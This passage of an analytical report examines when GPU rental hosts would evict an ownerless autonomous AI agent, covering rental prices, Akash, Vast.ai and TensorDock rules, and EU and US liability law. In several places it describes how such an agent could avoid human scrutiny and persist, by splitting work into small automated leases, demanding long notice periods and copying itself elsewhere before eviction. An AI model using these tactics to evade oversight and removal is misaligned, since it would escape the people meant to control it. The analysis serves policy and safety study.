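Market conditions can also reverse during a single lease. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz writes that new supply "flooded the market" in November 2025 and that sellers had regained pricing power by the second quarter of 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, gives an H100 rental price of $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month before. A host could therefore reach opposite conclusions about evicting the same tenant within a few months, even if the tenant had not changed.

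### Premiums and long leases

Hosts on these marketplaces usually set the price, so tenants rarely negotiate a higher one. An agent pays a premium when it accepts a more expensive offer, perhaps because that host has a better record or promises a later end date.

A tenant paying 10% above the market for eight H100s gives the host an extra $1,296 over thirty days, about thirteen times the cost of a 6-hour refill. Falling prices can also leave an existing tenant paying a premium. A month after locking in the late-October price for eight B300s, a tenant would be paying $4.24 an hour more than a newcomer, or about $9,200 over ninety days.

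A long lease can be worth even more. If the data centre evicts a tenant who would have stayed ninety days and then takes customers who stay one day each, it has a 6-hour gap after each customer. Each gap costs $99. Over ninety days the gaps add up to about 430 hours and cost the data centre about $7,100, even though every customer pays the full price.

Hosts accept lower prices to avoid those gaps. Vast.ai lets them offer discounts that grow with the length of the rental. In October, one Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year contract, compared with 87,000 yuan for a one-year lease elsewhere in the country, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That discount of about 3% is small compared with the 20% of the time that a machine at 80% occupancy is unrented.

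An agent designed to stay running would probably want long leases, much as Dogariu and Pouwelse's file-sharing servers keep their rent paid weeks ahead. This advantage shrinks in a shortage, because companies also ask for long terms and the host can replace one long-term tenant with another.

### Can an agent outbid everyone else?

Some sceptics doubt that hosts will face this choice often, because an ownerless agent has to compete for computing power with companies that have stronger models and can usually do its work better or more cheaply. Someone who had GPT-3 to themselves in 2011 could have made a fortune, but a business built on it today would quickly lose its customers to rivals using current models. The agent has to keep up with the best-funded buyers, and running the largest downloadable models is expensive for anyone without a big operation.

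Prices in 2026 give this argument some support. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), relaying an analysis by Axios, reports that H100 rents rose over the year, while the price of tokens, the units of text in which companies sell AI output, had fallen significantly by November. An agent that rents a GPU and sells raw model output therefore pays more for the GPU and earns less per token. Human businesses face similar pressure. Scogo, an Indian company that runs AI agents around the clock for its clients, told Mint that it "may end up burning money on them" because its earlier contracts had not allowed for the computing bills.

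Falling token prices hurt an agent less if it sells finished work. Prices fell partly because cheaper open models became available, and the agent could run those models too and get more done in each rented hour. An agent that steals or runs scams does not depend on token prices.

An agent needs only one machine that nobody else wants at the asking price, so it doesn't have to outbid the whole market. If Akash's GPUs were 60% occupied, 40% of their hours went unsold, and an agent could have rented those hours without competing with other customers.

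If competition does hold the agent to the market price, d is zero. Market conditions still affect which hosts the agent can rent from, since it would struggle to find a machine in a shortage and could easily afford one in a glut. Ownerless agents are therefore most likely to end up with the hosts that would lose the most by evicting them.

### Whether to look at all

To improve its estimate of q, the host has to investigate, which takes time. That time is well spent only if the result could change whether the host keeps or evicts the tenant.

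The value of a look can be written as

$$V = s(q_1H - E) - K$$

where s is the chance that the look turns up a warning sign, q₁ is the extra chance of harm once it has, E is the full cost of eviction, and K is the cost of looking. When E is larger than q₁H, the host would ignore even a warning sign, so the look only costs it K.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that one tenant in 1,000 is harmful, and that a half-hour check catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The check flags about one tenant in 95, and only about one in 21 of those is actually harmful. The hobbyist's expected loss from keeping a flagged tenant is then about $48. If a 6-hour refill costs $1.20, eviction makes sense, but each check is worth only about 49 cents and takes $10 of the hobbyist's time at $20 an hour. If a 20-day refill costs $96, the hobbyist would not evict a flagged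 tenant, so the check has no value.

The data centre does only slightly better. Its expected loss from a flagged tenant is about $950. If refilling takes 6 hours, each check is worth about $9 but costs $25, for half an hour of a technician's time at $50 an hour. Checking would start to pay if about one tenant in 400 were harmful. If refilling takes 5 days, the data centre would not evict even a flagged tenant, so it has no financial reason to check.

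These figures get worse for a host with many small leases. A host with ten RTX 4090s, each rented to a new customer every day, signs 300 leases a month. Each brings in $4.80 of margin, for a total of $1,440. Checking every lease for half an hour would take 150 hours, nearly a full-time job, and cost $3,000, while the expected benefit is under $150. Software accepts the leases and collects the money, and even a host that is neither careless nor greedy has no financial reason to inspect them.

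A program that scanned every lease for a fraction of a cent would make K almost zero. Anil Murty's proposed list of unwanted applications for Akash works roughly this way. Even so, the scan would flag about three harmless customers a month among the 300, and it is useful only if harmful tenants look different from ordinary ones. Finding an AI agent would not be enough, because Akash Network has planned for a future in which agents, rather than human engineers, are the main buyers of computing power. Evicting every tenant that looked like an agent would turn away the customers such a marketplace was built to attract.

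Isolation further weakens a host's incentive to investigate. The startups that Tom's Hardware describes run strangers' work in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, with encrypted communication, so that malicious code cannot reach the host's files. This is good practice, but it also lowers H, because a harmful tenant can do less damage to the host's machine. The host then has less reason to care what the tenant does to other people, and the encryption leaves the host with less to inspect.

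Investigating can also give the host knowledge that might later count against it legally, which adds to K. A complaint lowers K by giving the host free evidence, but an orderly tenant, by definition, never prompts one.

Large customers are an exception. A company negotiating a long reservation of eight H100s will usually talk to someone on the host's side about price, support and delivery, and the host learns who it is dealing with in the process. An agent could avoid these conversations by splitting its work into many small automated leases.

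### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

| Input | How well known in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rent for H100s and newer data-centre chips | Measured daily, though the methods differ |
| Rent for gaming cards | Listed prices, which vary widely between machines |
| Electricity saved while a machine is empty | Assumed here, but easy for a host to measure |
| Occupancy | Reported by the marketplaces themselves |
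| Refill time | Estimated from occupancy and a guess at lease length |
| How long the tenant would have stayed | Known only where the lease has a fixed end |
| Lost bookings | Set at zero in the worked cases |
| Chance that a tenant is harmful, and its cost to the host | Guesses |

Rental price data is becoming more reliable. Around the start of December 2026, S&P Global Energy launched daily American price assessments for four Nvidia data-centre chips, covering both on-demand and interruptible rentals. They do not cover gaming cards, so they will not help hobbyist hosts. Prices for the same chip also differ by measure. EconoTimes' index of completed rentals put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The outlet warns against comparing the two directly because they use different data and time windows. If the host received the higher price less Vast.ai's markup,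 its margin on eight H100s would be about $21 an hour instead of $16.50.

A host can learn fairly little from marketplace-wide averages about how long it would take to replace a tenant. Akash had taken in only about $5 million of compute spending in total by early 2026, according to Javed, so a few large customers could change its occupancy figure substantially. Vast.ai's dashboard gives hosts occupancy rates and other market statistics, and a host with a year of its own records could make an even better estimate.

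The chance of harm and its cost are much harder to estimate. No one has confirmed an ownerless agent as a tenant, so there is no record of how often one harms its host or what the host then pays. The expected loss is the product of the two estimates, so if each is too low by a factor of ten, the expected loss is too low by a factor of a hundred. An error that large could lead a data centre to keep a tenant through a 20-day glut when it should have evicted it on the first day.

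## What marketplace rules reward and penalise

The worked cases of the hobbyist and the data centre assume that a host loses no business by evicting a tenant, though a marketplace may lower its rating or fine it for ending a lease. Marketplaces mostly wrote the rules for these penalties with broken machines in mind. The rules reward hosts for staying online and completing leases, and usually treat a host that evicts a tenant it distrusts much like one with a faulty power supply.

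### Leaving a lease on Akash

An Akash host can end an ordinary lease at any time by sending the blockchain a message that closes its bid. According to Akash Network's guide for operators, this stops the tenant's software, ends the payments and lets the host recover its own deposit. The host therefore pays no fine. Closing one lease doesn't take the machine offline, so it shouldn't hurt the uptime record that separates established hosts from new ones.

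A host may still lose some reputation by evicting a tenant. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a specification by Artur Troian, says that some hosts put off necessary repairs because they fear that cutting tenants off without warning will damage their reputation. Unlike a human tenant, an AI agent that the eviction has shut down cannot complain in the chat channels where customers compare hosts.

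Eviction is also harder on such an agent than on a person. When a host closes a lease, the deployment pauses until the tenant sends a message to reopen bidding, whereas when the tenant closes it, the blockchain automatically posts a new order for the same software. A person can send that message from a laptop, but an agent whose only copy ran on the host's machine can't, and the rest of its money stays in escrow because only the tenant can withdraw it.

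The host receives the manifest, which names the tenant's image (the packaged software the container will run), only after the lease has started. A host that objects to the software therefore cannot refuse the lease beforehand and has to evict the tenant.

### The notice period in AEP-82

Troian's specification, numbered AEP-82 in Akash's list of proposals, would make some evictions slower. It works as follows:

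1. The tenant may state a minimum notice period in its order. The default limits are 1 hour and 30 days.
2. The blockchain rejects bids from hosts that offer no notice or too little. A host may also offer notice to a tenant that did not ask for it.
3. When the tenant accepts a bid, the lease records the notice period that the host offered.
4. To evict the tenant, the host sends a message that gives a reason and starts the clock. The blockchain rejects any attempt by the host to close the lease before the deadline.
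5. Until then the tenant keeps the machine and pays the full rate. It can leave at any time, and if its escrow runs out the lease closes at once.
6. After the deadline, either side can close the lease.

At $6 an hour, the price in the earlier Akash example, a host that had agreed to 24 hours' notice would collect another $144 before the tenant had to leave. With 30 days' notice, it would collect $4,320. The host loses no rent during the notice period, but it can't evict the tenant quickly. The specification makes no exception for suspected crime, so a host that had agreed to 30 days' notice could have to keep serving the tenant for a month after finding alarming evidence.

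The specification's examples are maintenance, retiring old hardware and moving resources. They don't include a tenant the host distrusts, although the rule would protect that tenant too. Most bids on Akash arrive within two minutes, so even an hour's notice might be enough for an agent to rent another machine and copy itself there, in which case the eviction would only displace it. An agent designed to keep running could demand the full 30 days' notice, but it would receive fewer bids, probably from the hosts most eager for business.

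Akash Network lists AEP-82 as final, with a completion date of 11 June 2026. The specification targets message formats that were already active on the network, but it gives no activation date for the new rule on the live network. Hosts must also opt in for each lease, so a given Akash lease may not carry a notice period even though the proposal is final.

A blockchain can reject a message but can't keep a server running, so a host that had promised 30 days could still delete the tenant's containers or unplug the server. AEP-82 sets no fine for this. The operators' guide describes a rare fault in which a lease stays open on the blockchain after the software behind it has stopped, and a host could cause the same state on purpose.

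A host is paid while the lease is open, and nothing in AEP-82 makes payment depend on whether the tenant's software is running. A human tenant would presumably notice an outage and close the lease. If the tenant were an AI agent whose only copy and only keys were on the failed machine, there might be no one to close the lease, and the host could keep collecting payment until the escrow was empty. If the agent had deposited a month's rent at $6 an hour, the host could collect up to $4,320 after the machine failed.

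Akash's payment rules may give a dishonest host a reason to shut down a well-behaved agent and keep quiet about it. This is an inference from the rules, and there is no known case of it. The sum involved would often be small, since the operators' guide gives a default deposit of only 5 AKT.

### Akash's tools for refusing tenants

Akash hosts have wanted more control over their tenants for years. Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group* lists five meetings from 22 December 2022 to 28 February 2023. It aimed to give hosts control over the applications on their systems, and its first goal was to agree on the problem it was solving.

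A month after the last of those meetings, the developers of Praetor, a program that helps people run Akash hosts, proposed a way to do some of this. In Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding*, they requested about $50,000 in AKT from the community's funds. They planned a dashboard where hosts could close leases and reject particular wallets, along with a way to ban chosen images, and expected to finish within five months.

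Another route was to build the wallet filter into Akash's own host software. A proposed code change, Akash Network's *feat: content moderation for provider based on deployer address*, includes a sample file in which the host lists the wallet addresses it won't serve. The host can see a tenant's address before the lease begins, when it can still decline to bid. But anyone can create a new wallet in seconds, so an address list works best against tenants, including some agents, that have a reason to keep the same address, such as a reputation or an account with other services.

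The operators' guide includes a script that a host can run on a timer to close every lease that uses an unwanted image, though the guide calls this method suboptimal. The script can act only after a lease has started, and each closure triggers an automatic restart of the host's Akash software. A tenant can also avoid the ban by publishing the same software under a new name. The script would help against an ownerless agent only if the agent used a distinctive image.

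Murty's proposal, AEP-38, would replace this patchwork with a shared list and a proper interface. It was still a draft in July 2026, with a target date of 31 December 2026, four years after the working group first met. Akash took Troian's notice period, which protects tenants, from first draft to final in 50 days. The notice period was quicker partly because a timer is much easier to specify than a list of offensive software for every region.

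Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024), numbered AEP-39, is a smaller change that Akash finished the day before AEP-82. It shows tenants why a lease ended. Tenants had often blamed the host when their own money had run out or their own software had crashed. The change clears hosts that did nothing wrong, and hosts that quietly evicted a tenant can no longer use this confusion as cover. AEP-82 goes further by storing the host's stated reason on the lease itself. Neither proposal turns these reasons into a rating, but together they give better data to anyone counting how often a host ends leases early.

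### What Vast.ai expects of a host

Vast.ai requires a much firmer commitment from hosts. Once a renter accepts an offer, the host can't change the price, the hardware or the end date in the contract. Raising the price or taking the machine off the market affects only future renters. If one customer has rented two of a machine's four GPUs until March and another has rented the other two until June, the host has to keep the whole machine running until June.

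Vast.ai tells hosts to leave maintenance until every contract has ended. For urgent repairs, a host can schedule a maintenance window, which warns renters to save their work. Vast.ai's instructions give no procedure for removing a renter the host distrusts. The full terms are in the hosting agreement that every host accepts at sign-up. Hosts also have no established way to message renters, so they can't investigate by simply asking a renter what it is doing.

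Hosts control how long they commit for. A nervous host could list its machine with an end date a day or two away and keep renewing the offer, so no renter could stay much longer than that without the host's consent. It would lose customers who want long leases, and with them the savings from less idle time between renters, which came to about $7,100 over ninety days in the data centre example.

A machine's reliability score falls when the host breaks a contract, when the machine loses its connection, or when a renter's container won't start. Blocking one tenant could therefore lower the score as if the machine were broken. Restarting the machine during a rental also lowers the score, though by less if the host has scheduled maintenance beforehand. Machines that earn less lose fewer points for the same time offline, so an outage is likely to lower a data centre's score more than a hobbyist's.

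Verified status is separate from the score, though the two are related. An automated system verifies machines that pass Vast.ai's checks. The company's guide, *understanding verification*, says the system typically favours uptime of 99.99% or more, which allows a little over four minutes offline in thirty days. A host seeking verification can therefore rarely disconnect a machine to evict a tenant without hurting the machine's chances.

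A host that already has the badge runs less risk. It loses the badge when Vast.ai's software detects an error, and most errors clear within one or two hours of the repair. Hobbyists also tend to have less to protect, because the system gives priority to data-centre chips and to machines with eight high-end gaming cards. The hobbyist in the earlier example, who might evict a tenant to play games for an evening, would not qualify for the badge at all. The Vast.ai guide *verification stages* restricts verified status to dedicated machines, and a machine that its owner uses for gaming automatically fails.

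The same guide lists "Detected abuse or policy violations" among the common reasons for losing verified status, along with closed ports and failing storage. This is the closest thing in the guide to a penalty for hosting the wrong tenant, but the guide does not explain whether it covers abuse by renters or only by hosts. If it covers renters, a host whose machine sent out attacks could lose its badge and would have some reason to watch for attackers, but the software would have nothing to detect if the tenant was orderly.

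### Marketplaces that put a price on interruptions

TensorDock pays hosts in ordinary money through Stripe rather than in tokens. It is a useful comparison because it sets penalties in dollars, while other marketplaces rely on a score. Its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) requires 100% uptime. If a server goes down for between two minutes and an hour through the host's fault, the host pays five hours' earnings. For longer outages, the host pays five times the hourly earnings for every hour, and the money goes to the customer. A host that loses a customer's data can owe up to the previous month's earnings on that server.

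Applied to the two hosts from the worked cases, assuming that each machine was rented for the whole of the previous month, the charges would be:

| What happens | Hobbyist earning $0.30 an hour | Data centre earning $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection of a few minutes | $1.50 | $90 |
| Outage of one day | $36 | $2,160 |
| Loss of the customer's data, at most | $216 | $12,960 |

A data centre with another customer waiting needed only a 0.5% extra chance of harm to justify evicting a tenant, but would need about 11% if the eviction counted as a one-day outage. TensorDock can also close a host's account and seize its earlier earnings after a serious breach of the agreement, and a host that cut off paying customers at will would risk both.

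TensorDock, unlike AEP-82, makes an exception for security. If a host's security system interrupts a customer because it detected malicious traffic, the interruption doesn't count as downtime and the host pays nothing. The rule is sensible but rather narrow, since it protects a host that blocks an attack in progress but would not protect one that disconnected an agent for having no owner.

A host with documented evidence of illegal activity may ask to end its agreement with TensorDock. TensorDock then pays only for the time before the notice and gets 14 days of free access to the servers to move the customer's data to another host. For the data centre, those 14 days would mean giving up about $6,000 in rent. The host would also leave the marketplace altogether, since it is ending the whole agreement rather than one lease.

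Gathering that evidence is difficult too. Hosts may not look at customers' data, or enter any server a customer is using, without TensorDock's written consent. They also promise not to disclose customers' confidential information. That clause, unlike the one protecting TensorDock's own information, states no exception for disclosures that the law or an authority requires. These promises are reasonable, since customers are renting a stranger's computer, but they mostly prevent hosts from looking for proof they could act on. Without proof, a host with an orderly tenant can only give a month's written notice before taking the server out of service.

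Other marketplaces rely on ratings. Clore.ai's *Server Rating System* ranks servers mainly by uptime, gives the best positions to those above 99%, and also credits rentals completed without problems. Higher-rated servers are more visible and get more rentals. A host that evicted a tenant would presumably lose the credit for that rental, even if the server never went offline.

RunPod's *maintenance and reliability* leaves hosts a little more room to remove a tenant. Any event that may affect customers' work lowers the host's reliability score unless it falls within scheduled maintenance, during which hosts may shut down machines with active users. A host could therefore schedule maintenance to remove a tenant without lowering its score. It couldn't do this often, because RunPod penalises excessive maintenance. RunPod also takes the machine off the market four days before planned maintenance,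 although hosts can choose immediate maintenance instead. The tenant might also resume its work afterwards.

### Deposits at risk and pay for idle machines

Token networks can also impose slashing, the automatic loss of tokens that a host has staked (deposited as security) when it breaks a network rule. If a network slashes hosts only for going offline, a host can close a lease properly, keep its machine connected and lose none of its stake. If a network slashes hosts for ending leases early, every eviction becomes more expensive. For example, if the data centre had staked $10,000 and would lose 5% of it, an eviction with a 6-hour refill would cost $599 instead of $99, and the extra chance of harm needed to justify it would rise from 0.5% to 3%.

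Slashing can also penalise a host that had a good reason to cut off a tenant, because the program that takes the tokens can check whether a machine answered or a lease ended, but can't easily check why. A network could let hosts appeal, but somebody would have to judge the evidence, and the host may have no right to collect any. Akash's host deposit does not work this way, since the host gets it back after closing its bid.

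Pay for idle machines has the opposite effect, because it reduces the income a host loses after an eviction. Vast.ai hosts can set a default job, which is their own program that runs while nobody is renting. If a default job on the data centre's eight H100s earned $4 an hour after electricity, a 6-hour refill would cost $75 instead of $99, and a 20-day refill $6,000 instead of $7,920. A network that paid hosts new tokens for keeping unrented machines available would have the same effect.

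Such payments help most in a glut, when eviction is otherwise most expensive. They make eviction cheaper for a host that already has a reason to evict, but they don't create that reason, because an orderly tenant is still worth more than the default job.

### Penalties for serving the wrong tenant

Uptime is easy to measure from outside, which probably explains much of this pattern. A marketplace can test a connection every minute, but to judge a tenant it would have to look inside a container it has promised to keep private. Customers also choose hosts partly by uptime, so marketplaces compete on it. Advertising how many suspicious tenants hosts had evicted would worry some honest customers.

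Some rules cover what tenants run. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy* lists prohibited activities and binds both hosts and clients, and Vast.ai's reference to detected abuse may apply to a host whose renter commits the abuse. Akash, which has no company between host and tenant, has let each host decide what software to accept. The Akash proposals, Vast.ai's verification guides and TensorDock's supplier agreement do not penalise a host for serving a tenant that has no owner or refuses to identify itself.

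The marketplace rules also offer no payment for reporting a tenant. A TensorDock host that reports a crime in order to leave the agreement gives up two weeks' rent, and a host on Akash or Vast.ai that reports one is not paid for its time. A host with an orderly AI tenant would first have to work out what to report, since none of these rules require a tenant to have an owner.

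## What the law asks of a host that does not know its tenant

No statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to make it an offence to rent a machine to an ownerless AI agent. A host's legal risk comes from how the tenant uses the machine and, under most rules, from how much the host knows about that use.

### No offence of hosting an ownerless agent

AI laws mostly apply to companies that build or use AI. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. A host that only rents out a GPU is normally neither. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to companies that train the largest models. As of September 2026, a ban on self-sovereign agents was still only something Dean Ball expected lawmakers to want.

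*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, sorts AI agents into three tiers by how much governance they share. In the loosest tier, persistent agents work through public infrastructure with no central governing authority. The report assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in every interaction. A host with an ownerless tenant may not meet even that assumption, because it may run no agents of its own.

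Courts also have no obvious party to hold liable. Qu and colleagues point out that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent actor, so liability usually falls on a developer, deployer or operator. They cite a 2025 case in Florida, where a federal judge let a lawsuit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. If no developer, deployer or operator can be found, a victim may well sue the host instead, but would still need legal grounds for the claim.

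### Europe: protected until the host knows

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets rules for services that store information at a customer's request, such as cloud computing and web hosting. GPU rental probably counts too, since the host's machine stores the tenant's software and data, but no court appears to have decided this. On a marketplace like Vast.ai, it is also unclear whether the provider is the company, the owner of the machine, or both.

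Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what a customer stores as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. If somebody claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A host that finds out can keep its protection by acting quickly to remove the material or block access to it.

These conditions are much older than AI agents. Van de Kerkhof writes in *To Host or Not to Host* that lawyers generally read the exemption as unchanged from the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000. He adds that the exemption seems to keep widening even though hosts have become far more important to public debate. According to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, a study of the directive, the EU's highest court protects a host only if its role is neutral rather than active. A host whose program bids on every order it can fill looks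 neutral, but it would no longer look neutral if it helped an agent hide from investigators.

A host that loses the exemption is liable only if whoever sues it can show that it broke some other law, such as a national law against helping with fraud.

The Act doesn't require hosts to look for crime. Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces Article 8, which rules out any general obligation "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". Under Article 7, hosts that choose to investigate in good faith do not lose their liability exemption merely for doing so. But Article 7 does not excuse them from acting on what they find, so a host that discovers a crime and does nothing is worse off than one that never checked.

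A host can also gain knowledge from other people's reports. Article 16 requires hosting services of every size to offer an electronic way to report illegal content. A report gives the host actual knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. If someone reported only that a tenant is an AI with no owner, the report would not qualify, because it describes nothing illegal. A hobbyist with one gaming card has probably never set up a reporting channel and may not know the rule exists.

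Article 18 applies at a lower threshold. A host that comes across information making it suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities. For example, if a technician repairing a server happened to see an agent's plan to poison a water supply, the host could not wait for proof before reporting it. The duty begins only when the host becomes aware of the information, so a host that never sees its tenants' files will rarely have to report anything. A court or regulator can also order a host to end an infringement even when the host is exempt from liability.

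A host outside Europe may have to follow these rules as well. Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* notes that the Act claims significant jurisdiction over companies based elsewhere. Eurojust's *Digital Services Act factsheet* (2024) gives the maximum fine for breaches as 6% of worldwide annual turnover. If the data centre in the worked cases earned $18 an hour all year, its turnover from that server would be about $158,000 and the maximum fine on it about $9,500. The hobbyist's maximum fine would be about $160. A fine that small would persuade few hobbyists to build a reporting system, let alone inspect a tenant nobody has complained about.

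### America: knowing is often not enough

American courts have recently made it hard to sue a business for serving a wrongdoer. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, arguing that they had aided ISIS by letting it recruit and raise money on their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies, even though it accepted for the sake of the case that they knew ISIS was using their services.

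The Court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It described the companies' relationship with ISIS, like their relationship with their other users, as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". A GPU host usually has a similar relationship with its tenants. The Court also found that the family had identified no duty requiring communication services to cut off customers after discovering that those customers were using the service for illicit ends. It left open whether such a duty might exist in other situations.

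This may protect hosts less than it protected the platforms. The platforms had billions of users, and the family never claimed that the attacker himself had used them, whereas an agent that attacked a hospital from a rented server would be running on the host's hardware. American courts weigh six factors to decide whether help was substantial, including the amount of assistance, how long it lasted, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer and the helper's state of mind. If a host had leased the agent eight H100s for ninety days, the amount and duration would count against it, but its ignorance and its distant relationship with the tenant would count in its favour.

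The Court also described cases that might come out differently, such as a business that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. Its example was a 1943 case in which a drug distributor mailed a customer far more morphine than normal. Renting out a GPU at the market price is ordinary business, but giving a tenant a new internet address each time somebody complained about the old one would probably not be.

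If an AI agent has no owner, the host could argue that there was no wrongdoer for it to help, because the Court spoke of helping "another person" commit a wrong and an AI agent is not a person in law. No court appears to have ruled on that argument. A judge might reject it by treating the agent as the tool of whoever released it, even if nobody can find them. The victim might also sue the host for its own negligence instead of for aiding and abetting. The victim would then have to show that the host owed a duty of care to strangers, which is difficult when the host had no warning.

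The next ruling went further, though only for copyright. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), music companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices linking subscribers' IP addresses to illegal copying. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for copyright infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified.

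A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The music companies could prove this intent by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide the service was not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), a law professor's commentary, says the decision seems to reject an older test, under which a provider could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

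Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to the rule. Under it, she wrote, an internet provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that another provider cut him off for years of piracy. A GPU host might likewise be able to safely accept an agent that it knows another host evicted for selling pirated films, as long as the new host did not encourage the piracy or design its service for it.

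Sotomayor also distinguished between knowing that some customers commit crimes and knowing that a particular customer will commit one, which matters for marketplaces with thousands of anonymous tenants. In a 2025 case about American gun makers, the Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally to Mexican drug cartels and that the manufacturers knew it, but that general knowledge did not make the manufacturers liable. Sotomayor contrasted this with someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A host that assumes a few of Akash's tenants are criminals is closer to the gun makers, while a host that knows its own tenant is about to rob a particular victim is closer to the person who hands over the gun.

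The way a host charges also helps protect it from liability for a tenant's copyright infringement. A company can be liable for a customer's infringement if it profits directly from it and has the right and ability to supervise the customer. A lower court rejected that claim against Cox because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. A GPU host likewise earns the same rent whether or not its tenant infringes. A host that took a percentage of an agent's revenue would have a weaker defence.

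### Not looking, and refusing to look

A host that never checks its tenants is not necessarily wilfully blind. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, choosing a model sold abroad that carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court held that a jury could treat the manufacturer as if it had known about the patent.

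The test requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. As the National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains, the Court rejected a looser standard because it would have covered people who merely knew of a risk and made no active effort to stay ignorant. The test therefore excludes careless people and most who are reckless.

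A host whose software accepts every order easily passes the test, since it has formed no belief about any tenant. A host that reads a detailed complaint, thinks it is probably true and tells its technician to delete the logs unread would probably fail. A wide range of conduct falls between these two examples. Courts have not put a number on "high probability", but it is far above the 0.5% chance of harm that could financially justify an eviction in the data centre example, so a host can have a good financial reason to act long before it has a legal one.

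Wilful blindness also matters only when the fact being avoided is legally significant. It was never illegal for a tenant to be an AI with no owner, so a host that suspects this and deliberately avoids finding out is not ignoring anything unlawful. The host would have a problem only if it suspected a particular unlawful use, and an orderly tenant gives it no reason to.

European law is stricter on this point in claims for damages. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the EU's highest court held that a host loses its protection from liability if it knew of facts that should have led a diligent business to recognise the illegality. A host that carelessly misses an obvious crime could therefore lose its protection in Europe without meeting the American test.

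| What the host knows | EU exemption | US civil claim for aiding the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant pays on time | Applies | Very likely fails |
| The tenant is an AI with no owner | Applies, since this is not illegal | Very likely fails |
| Some tenants on the marketplace are probably criminals | Applies | Very likely fails |
| This tenant is probably committing a crime, and the host avoids confirming it | Probably lost for damages claims | The host counts as knowing, but the victim must also show participation |
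| This tenant is committing a crime, according to a clear and detailed report | Lost unless the host acts quickly | Continued service alone may still not be enough |

In Europe a host can gain a little by not checking its tenants. Suppose the data centre is exempt from all liability while it knows nothing, and a check finds real evidence of crime in one lease out of 2,000, the rate implied by the earlier example. The data centre then has to evict the tenant to stay exempt, which costs $7,920 if the server stands empty for 20 days. That averages about $4 per check, compared with $25 for the technician's time, so the cost of the work is still the host's main reason not to look.

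Learning of a tenant's crimes hurts a host much more if it would keep the tenant anyway, because it loses its legal protection and remains exposed to liability for as long as the lease lasts. Such a host has a strong incentive not to check. If the tenant is law-abiding, checking finds nothing illegal and leaves the host's legal position unchanged.

### Rules that require little or no knowledge

Sanctions are the main exception, because the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can fine a person or company under American jurisdiction for dealing with a listed party even if they didn't know who it was. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation under the main sanctions statute was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. The $377,700 alone equals about 29 months of rent on eight H100s. OFAC usually seeks much less for an honest mistake. Since 2022, Britain has also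 been able to impose civil sanctions penalties without proving knowledge.

OFAC's sanctions list includes crypto wallet addresses, so checking a tenant's address against it can be worthwhile. An Akash host can see the address before it bids, and software can do the check in a fraction of a second. A clean result is weak evidence that the tenant isn't sanctioned, because a sanctioned group can create a new wallet, but the check protects the host from the most easily avoidable violation.

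Sanctions also need a target that somebody can own or control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block certain smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where crypto payments come from. The court held that the contracts were not property because nobody could change or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling may not protect an AI agent that has no owner, because the agent's funds look more like property than the Tornado Cash code did, but it suggests that sanctioning such an agent would be legally awkward.

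Governments can also sanction the host itself. Three Russian hosting businesses received this treatment in 2025:

- **Zservers.** In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company for supplying servers to users of LockBit, a ransomware programme that locks victims' files until they pay. The Treasury alleged that its administrators knew what the servers were for and gave a LockBit user a new internet address after a victim complained.
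- **Aeza Group.** The Treasury sanctioned Aeza in July. It alleged that the company had hosted ransomware, programs that steal passwords, and an online drug market.
- **Media Land.** The same three governments acted against this company in November. They alleged that it had served LockBit and other ransomware groups, and that its head had advertised on criminal forums and helped customers with technical problems.

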